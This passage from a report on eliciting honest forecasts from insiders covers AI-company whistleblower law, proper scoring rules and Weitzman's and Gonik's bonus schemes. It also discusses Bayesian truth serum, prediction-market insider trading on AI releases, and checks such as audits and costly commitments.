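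The effect on forecasts depends more on what the remaining staff believe than on who is right. Anyone who thinks Korbak lost a job for talking to METR has a reason to avoid outside researchers, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The people who stop talking probably won't be a random sample. Suppose 40 of 100 employees put the chance of a serious accident next year at 30%, and the other 60 put it at 5%. The average is 15%. If half of the worried group stops answering surveys, the average falls to about 11%, even though nobody has changed their mind or answered dishonestly.

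### What the law protects

Legal protection for AI employees has improved since 2024, when current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (reprinted by VentureBeat). They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

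California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, partly closes that gap. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. The act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A federal securities rule also bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

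METR, journalists and forecasting researchers are not on California's list of recipients for protected disclosures. An employee who tells the attorney general that a model could help someone build a biological weapon is probably protected. But the protection probably doesn't extend to telling a forecasting panel that the next model will finish training in March, or has a 40% chance of passing some benchmark, because these forecasts don't report danger or wrongdoing. Most near-term forecasts are like these, so insiders need their employer's permission to share them safely.

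## Rewards and checks that make honest forecasts pay

Even an insider with the employer's permission to share a forecast may gain by skewing it. An organizer can make honesty the better choice by paying for accuracy, or by making false claims risky or expensive. Payments work well when the insider has little else at stake in the forecast, but they become very expensive when the insider's career depends on it.

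### Why a quadratic payment rewards honesty

Suppose the cloud company asks its site manager for the probability that a third hall will open by June, and pays

payment = b × [1 − (outcome − report)²]

where the outcome is 1 if the hall opens and 0 if it doesn't. The squared term is the Brier score, so b is the payment for a perfect forecast. If the manager believes the probability is p and reports r, the expected squared error is

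p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when r equals p. The manager therefore earns most, on average, by reporting p. This makes the quadratic payment a *proper scoring rule*, a reward for accuracy whose expected value is highest when people report what they believe.

The penalty for a small lie is small. With b = $100, a report 10 percentage points too high costs the manager only $1 on average.

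Now suppose the manager also gains from a high number, because head office sends more chips to sites that look likely to open. If each unit of reported probability is worth c, the manager chooses r to maximize

c × r − b(r − p)²

Setting the derivative, c − 2b(r − p), to zero gives

r = p + c/(2b)

within the limits of 0 and 1. With b = $100 and c = $40, every report is 0.2 too high. The manager gains $8 from the higher number and loses $4 in accuracy pay.

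Head office can subtract 0.2 if it knows c. Unlike in the cheap-talk model, a manager who expects this correction has no reason to exaggerate more, because each extra unit of probability still brings $40 after the correction and the cost of exaggerating further keeps rising.

The correction fails at the top of the scale because everyone who believes the probability is 80% or more reports 100%, and head office can't tell them apart. If c reaches $200, everybody reports 100% and the forecast contains no information. Head office also can't correct reports precisely if it doesn't know the stake. If c could be anything from $0 to $80, a report of 70% could come from a belief anywhere between 30% and 70%.

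### Paying the insider to ignore the stake

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposed subtracting the forecaster's outside stake from the payment instead of from the forecast. In its example, a mayor will move a ceremony indoors if rain is likely, and the weather forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall. The mayor pays for accuracy but deducts whatever the forecaster gains from the decision, so the forecaster can't profit by steering it. The paper proved that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such a forecaster has this form.

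A decision-maker who knows the stake only roughly can limit misreporting but not eliminate it. Suppose the mayor knows what each decision is worth to the forecaster to within a range of $2. Boutilier's result implies that the forecaster can gain at most $4 by misreporting, and with b = $100 the report can be at most 0.2 from the truth. Misreporting also does limited damage because the forecaster has the most reason to lie when the forecast is close to the mayor's threshold, where the mayor is nearly indifferent between the two decisions.

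A larger payment for accuracy also shrinks the shift, but it can be expensive. If a promotion worth $50,000 depends on the forecast, b would have to be $500,000 for a single question to keep the shift to 0.05. Boutilier therefore recommends this approach for experts whose interests are small compared with the decision-maker's or already close to them.

Even forecasters with no outside stake may misreport, because the proof assumes that people care only about their average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that the quadratic rule is not proper for people who dislike risk. For example, someone who values money by its square root and believes an event is 80% likely will report about 74%, because a forecast closer to 50% makes the payment vary less between outcomes. Organizers can avoid this by paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, since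 the score then changes only the chance of winning.

The same paper notes that a proper rule may not pay insiders enough to become informed. With b = $100, an insider who knows nothing earns $75 by answering 50%. Spending a day to find out the answer for certain adds $25, too little to motivate most engineers.

### Weitzman's bonus for managers who forecast their own output

Like salespeople whose forecasts become their quotas, Soviet factory managers had a reason to forecast low. In 1971 the Soviet government began introducing a bonus that rewarded ambitious forecasts. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyzes how the bonus worked.

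Planners first set a starting target and a bonus for meeting it. The manager then submits a forecast, and each forecast unit above the starting target adds b to the planned bonus. (From here on, b is this rate, not the scale of an accuracy payment.) At the end of the year, each unit produced beyond the forecast adds a to the bonus, and each unit short of it subtracts g. The rates must satisfy a < b < g.

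Consider what happens if the manager raises the forecast by one unit. If output turns out to be high enough, that unit earns b instead of a, for a gain of b − a. If output falls short, the manager earns b but pays g, for a loss of g − b. At the best forecast these balance:

P(short) × (g − b) = P(not short) × (b − a)
P(short) = (b − a) ÷ (g − a)

With rates of 1, 2 and 5, this is 1/4, so the best forecast is the 25th percentile of the manager's own expectations. A manager who thinks sales are equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120 units would forecast 90. The company knows which percentile it has asked for, so it won't mistake 90 for the expected figure of 100. It could also offer three small bonuses, with b at 1.2, 3 and 4.8, to get the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

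The salesperson who was sure of selling 100 units gained $20,000 by forecasting 80 under the quota system. If the rates are $1,000, $2,000 and $5,000, the sales-related bonus is:

| Forecast | Bonus if sales are 100 |
|---|---|
| 80 | $180,000 |
| 100 | $200,000 |
| 120 | $140,000 |

Forecasting 80 now costs the salesperson $20,000.

Weitzman suggested setting the rate for overshooting by the value of an unexpected extra unit, the rate for forecasting by the value of a unit promised in advance, and the rate for undershooting by the cost of a one-unit shortfall. A factory whose output many other factories depend on should therefore have a high undershooting rate, g, which leads it to forecast cautiously.

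An outside stake distorts this scheme too. Scheele, a supply chain researcher, notes that demand forecasts often run too high when salespeople are paid for sales volume, because they want plenty of stock. If each extra unit forecast is worth another $1,000 to the salesperson, b effectively rises from $2,000 to $3,000, and the salesperson's best forecast moves from the 25th percentile to the median. Risk aversion lowers the best forecast.

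### How a rising target undermines the bonus

Managers who expect this year's output to raise next year's starting target have a reason to produce less. If the rates are again 1, 2 and 5, and each unit produced this year raises next year's target by 0.8 units, then each unit also lowers next year's bonus by 1.6, because the bonus falls by 2 for every unit of target. A unit beyond the forecast adds only 1 to this year's bonus, so the manager stops producing once the forecast is met.

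The best forecast also drops, from the 25th percentile to about the 12th, even for a manager who looks only one year ahead. Raising the forecast by one unit and producing that unit now brings 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, while the loss from falling short is still 3. If the target rises one-for-one with output, the manager gains nothing from any increase.

Soviet planners meant to avoid this by fixing each year's targets and rates at the start of a five-year plan. Weitzman thought this made the problem much less acute but did not remove it, and he couldn't establish whether the planners kept to the fixed targets and rates. They had adjusted earlier bonus schemes to reduce differences between enterprises. Grigoriadis states in lecture slides that the scheme did not work in practice.

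A company that copies the scheme could promise not to use one year's results to set the next year's target, but the promise is hard to keep because last year's sales are good evidence about next year's.

### Gonik's scheme at IBM Brazil

In 1978, Jacob Gonik described a similar bonus for IBM's salespeople in Brazil. Chen (2005), in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, explains that each salesperson forecast the sales in a territory, and the company based pay on both the forecast and the result. Pay for a given sales figure was highest if the forecast had matched it. Selling more always raised pay, whatever the forecast, so the salesperson had a reason to keep working after reaching the forecast.

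Gonik reported that the scheme worked, but he designed it, and his account doesn't show how much accuracy improved or whether rising targets later eroded the benefit.

Chen tested the idea in a model in which the salesperson knows whether the market is good or bad and the company doesn't. The salesperson's best forecast differed from expected sales by the same amount in both markets, so the company could work out the truth and plan production. But a different arrangement earned the company more in Chen's numerical comparison. It offered a choice of two ordinary contracts, such as these (with invented figures):

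- $60,000 plus $100 for each unit sold
- $40,000 plus $300 for each unit sold

The second contract pays more above 100 units, so choosing it reveals that the market is good. Chen attributes the two contracts' advantage to effort, because they can encourage different amounts of work in good and bad markets, while under Gonik's scheme the salesperson works equally hard in both. Gonik's scheme still seems more useful to a forecaster because it produces a number instead of a choice between "above 100" and "below 100".

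### Bayesian truth serum for answers that nobody can check soon

All these payments have to wait until the outcome is known. Someone who asks a laboratory's staff whether a research program will eventually fail may have to wait ten years. In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed a payment that the organizer can calculate immediately, called *Bayesian truth serum*. As in Prelec's later "surprisingly popular" method, each person gives an answer and predicts what share of colleagues will give each answer. The main part of the score is

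ln(actual share giving your answer ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. The rest of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

Honesty pays because people's own experience affects what they expect others to have seen. Suppose everyone knows that either 60% or 20% of staff have seen serious problems, with equal chances. Somebody who has seen problems will think the 60% case more likely, and will expect half of all staff to have seen them. Somebody who hasn't will expect a third. If everybody else is honest, the expected scores for the answer are:

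| | Answer "it will fail" | Answer "it won't" |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen problems | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| Has seen none | −0.28 | +0.05 |

Both groups do best by telling the truth. The method needs a large group whose members would interpret the same evidence in the same way. Like the "surprisingly popular" method, it can reward a mistaken minority.

Colluding respondents can defeat truth serum. If all the staff agree to answer "it won't fail" and to predict that everyone else will too, each of them scores zero, which loses them almost nothing and keeps the bad news hidden. They could also try to raise their scores by predicting that only 5% will answer "it will fail" and then all giving that answer, which earns each of them an answer score of ln(20), or 3.0. The prediction score cancels this gain only if the organizer gives it equal weight. Truth serum therefore seems a poor choice for a small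 team whose members talk every day and all want the program to continue.

### How prediction markets pay insiders, and how little

A prediction market rewards people for correcting a wrong price, without anyone having to identify the insiders first. If a share pays $1 when a model is released by Friday and costs 40 cents, an employee who knows the release is set for Thursday makes 60 cents on each share. Buying also pushes the price up, so everyone else can infer that a release is more likely.

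The evidence suggests that prediction markets get most of their accuracy from a well-informed minority of traders. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) summarizes a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of 1.72 million accounts on Polymarket, a large prediction market. The researchers found that 3.14% of accounts, or about 54,000, did most to move prices toward the right answer, and they identified 1,950 accounts as possible insiders. Skilled outsiders may therefore supply much of the accuracy. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, one of the researchers reports that markets correctly predicted 78% of companies' earnings outcomes a day ahead, while analysts predicted 62%. Markets made up of employees have also beaten official forecasters, for example at Ford.

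Thin trading weakens the reward. Some markets use a sponsor-funded automated trader that always offers a price. With a common design and a funding parameter of $1,000, an insider who moves the price from 50% to a correct 80% expects to make about $193, which is very little for someone who could lose their job over the trade. A company that wants a release to look likely could make the same move without any information, at an expected cost of about $223.

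Other traders can profit by reversing such manipulation, so it shouldn't last in a busy market. In a quiet one, it may last long enough for a journalist to quote the price. *ForesightFlow* (2026) warns that prediction markets tend to become widely cited while trading is still thin and single trades move prices a lot. However, *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found smaller forecast errors in markets with wide gaps between buying and selling prices, and suggests that niche markets attract informed specialists. Low trading volume alone therefore doesn't prove that a forecast is bad.

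Employees who can change the outcome are a more serious problem. An engineer who holds 10,000 shares that pay $1 each if a model is *not* released by Friday could report a doubtful bug on Thursday and collect $10,000. The market would then have made the release less predictable. According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, 87.5% of documented insider cases concern contracts of the form "Will event X occur by date Y?" Forecasters of AI releases want this kind of contract, but a single engineer can influence how it resolves.

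In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, Macey and Enriques (2026) compare such contracts to life insurance on a stranger, which courts refuse to enforce because it gives the buyer a reason to want the stranger dead. They would let lawfully informed people trade but bar exchanges from listing contracts on detailed outcomes that traders can control. That ban would probably rule out most markets on AI release dates.

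### Suspected insider trading on AI releases

OpenAI dismissed an employee in 2026 for using confidential information in prediction markets. A spokesperson said company policy forbids this, but OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The data firm Unusual Whales has flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspicious, many of them on the release dates of OpenAI products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

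The largest reported group of bets concerned OpenAI's web browser, launched in 2025. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that 13 accounts, all opened within 40 hours of the announcement and with no earlier activity, bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to Drew in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

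A trader called AlphaRacoon was suspected of using inside information from Google. Card Player repeats a social media claim that the trader made more than $150,000 by predicting the early release of Gemini 3.0, then won 22 of 23 bets on Google's annual search rankings. In May 2026, American authorities charged a Google employee with insider trading over bets on the search rankings, but not over the Gemini release. The bets on the rankings had made about $1.2 million (Shome, 2026, *Google Employee's Near-Perfect Polymarket Bets End in Insider Trading Charges*).

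Apart from the dismissal, the evidence on AI releases consists of suspicious patterns. A new account that makes one large bet could belong to an employee, or to an outsider who noticed a test page and didn't want others to copy the trade. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir screened two years of Polymarket trades and flagged 210,718 trader-market pairs. The traders in these pairs won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in unusual profits. Profitability was one of the signals used to flag trades, so the selection method partly explains the high win rate. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that some of the trades could be coincidences or hedges.

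These studies don't show how much the suspected insiders improved forecasts of AI releases. Mitts and Ofir estimated profits, not accuracy, and the results for Polymarket as a whole mostly cover other subjects. The browser bets came less than two days before the launch, which suggests they were of little benefit to anyone planning months ahead.

Insiders also profit most by trading before the price reflects what they know, which gives them a reason to hide it for as long as they can. One suspected insider first traded on the February 2026 American and Israeli strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price still implied a 17% chance of a strike. Six new accounts made about $1.2 million on that contract, but anyone watching the price had learned very little.

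### What the law and the platforms allow

American law on insider trading in shares mostly doesn't apply to prediction markets, because few of their contracts count as securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) instead relies on its anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1. Mitts and Ofir explain that people may trade on information they obtained lawfully, provided they don't deceive anyone. But an employee who bets on a secret release date may break the rule, because using an employer's confidential information for personal gain can count as fraud against the employer.

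The CFTC confirmed in February 2026 that it would apply the rule to prediction markets. In April, federal prosecutors brought the first criminal case over insider trading on such a market, against an Army sergeant accused of betting on a classified operation. The Google case followed in May. In June, the CFTC proposed a rule on which contracts are against the public interest. A bill in Congress, H.R. 7004, would restrict trading by federal officials and their staff but wouldn't cover employees of AI companies.

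The two largest platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, face different rules. The CFTC supervises Kalshi as an exchange and requires it to watch for fraud. Polymarket's original site has hosted most of the documented suspicious trading, and its legal status is unclear, though the company has been planning a regulated return to the United States. According to Gizmodo, the platforms at first seemed to welcome informed bets. By June 2026, they were trying to curb insider trading, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

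Macey and Enriques oppose a general ban on informed trading because accurate prices are the only useful thing a prediction market produces. Mitts and Ofir reply, in effect, that some of the information is stolen and that the profits come from ordinary traders who don't have it. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found little sign that insiders drive away the professional traders who keep the market running. Informed trades moved prices more in markets about a single company or person than in broad ones, but professionals earned twice as much per contract in the single-subject markets because other traders bet too heavily on "yes". Forecasters should probably adjust "yes" prices in those markets downward to correct for that bias.

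A company can avoid most of the legal problems of collecting its staff's forecasts by running a private market, as Google and Ford did. It should still keep people who control a release date from betting on that date.

### Checks that need no payment for accuracy

**Published track records** give forecasters a reputation to lose. They have to include every forecast, not only the successes. Average scores are safer than rankings, which can reward exaggeration. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) gives an example of a contest in which a forecaster who believes 80% does best by reporting 84.3%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes a leading forecaster on a question that would soon bring many points if the answer was "yes", but could resolve to "no" only years later, when the points would no longer matter to the forecaster. Having all questions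 resolve on a fixed, fairly early date avoids the temptation to overstate the chance of "yes".

**Sources with opposed interests** can correct each other. The site manager fears a shortage of chips, while a finance director may be blamed for idle ones. Averaging their forecasts removes the bias only if both shade their forecasts by the same amount in opposite directions, which is unlikely. Showing each of them the other's reasons and asking for evidence works better. If the manager doesn't mention that the transformer is late, the finance director has good reason to. This works only if both know the facts and want different outcomes. If both would lose their jobs if head office canceled the campus, neither will mention the transformer.

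**Audits** deter lies about facts. Someone who would gain $4,000 from a false claim, with a 10% chance that an audit exposes it, must expect a penalty above $40,000 to be deterred. An auditor can't prove a forecast was dishonest by showing that the event didn't happen, since an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. But an auditor can check whether the company ordered the transformer, and whether the manager gave colleagues a different probability on the same day. Insiders should therefore give the facts behind their forecasts and keep dated copies.

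**Costly commitments** let people show confidence by risking money. Suppose a place in the queue for grid power is worth V to a developer who builds, and one who doesn't build loses a deposit D. Applying is worthwhile only if the chance of building, p, satisfies

p × V > (1 − p) × D, or p > D ÷ (V + D)

If the place is worth $300,000 a megawatt and the deposit is $50,000, the amount Texas requires, any developer with more than a 14% chance of building will apply. The deposit removes the least serious projects but leaves many that will probably fail. To deter every developer with less than a 50% chance of building, the deposit would have to equal the value of the place. Rich companies may also accept a loss that a smaller rival with a better project can't afford.

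### What each method assumes

Each of these methods is unreliable if its main assumption fails, so an organizer should choose the one whose assumption is most likely to hold. Several also work well together. For example, a small payment for accuracy gives people a reason to think carefully, while an audit of the underlying facts limits how much they can misreport without being caught.

| Method | What it assumes | What happens otherwise |
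|---|---|---|
| Quadratic payment | The outcome will soon be known, and outside stakes are small or known | Reports shift toward whatever benefits the forecaster |
| Weitzman's or Gonik's bonus | Good results won't raise later targets | Managers forecast low and hold back output |
| Bayesian truth serum | A large group interprets evidence alike and doesn't collude | Respondents can agree on a false answer at little cost |
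| Prediction market | Trading is legal and busy, and traders can't change the outcome | Insiders stay away, or profit by causing what they bet on |
| Published track record | Forecasters care about their reputation, and every forecast counts | People publish their successes or exaggerate to win |
| Opposed sources | Both know the facts and want different outcomes | Both hide the same bad news |
| Audit | Records can confirm the facts, and penalties exceed the likely gain | Lying remains worthwhile |
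| Costly commitment | The cost is high enough to deter people with weak projects | Doubtful projects stay in the count |
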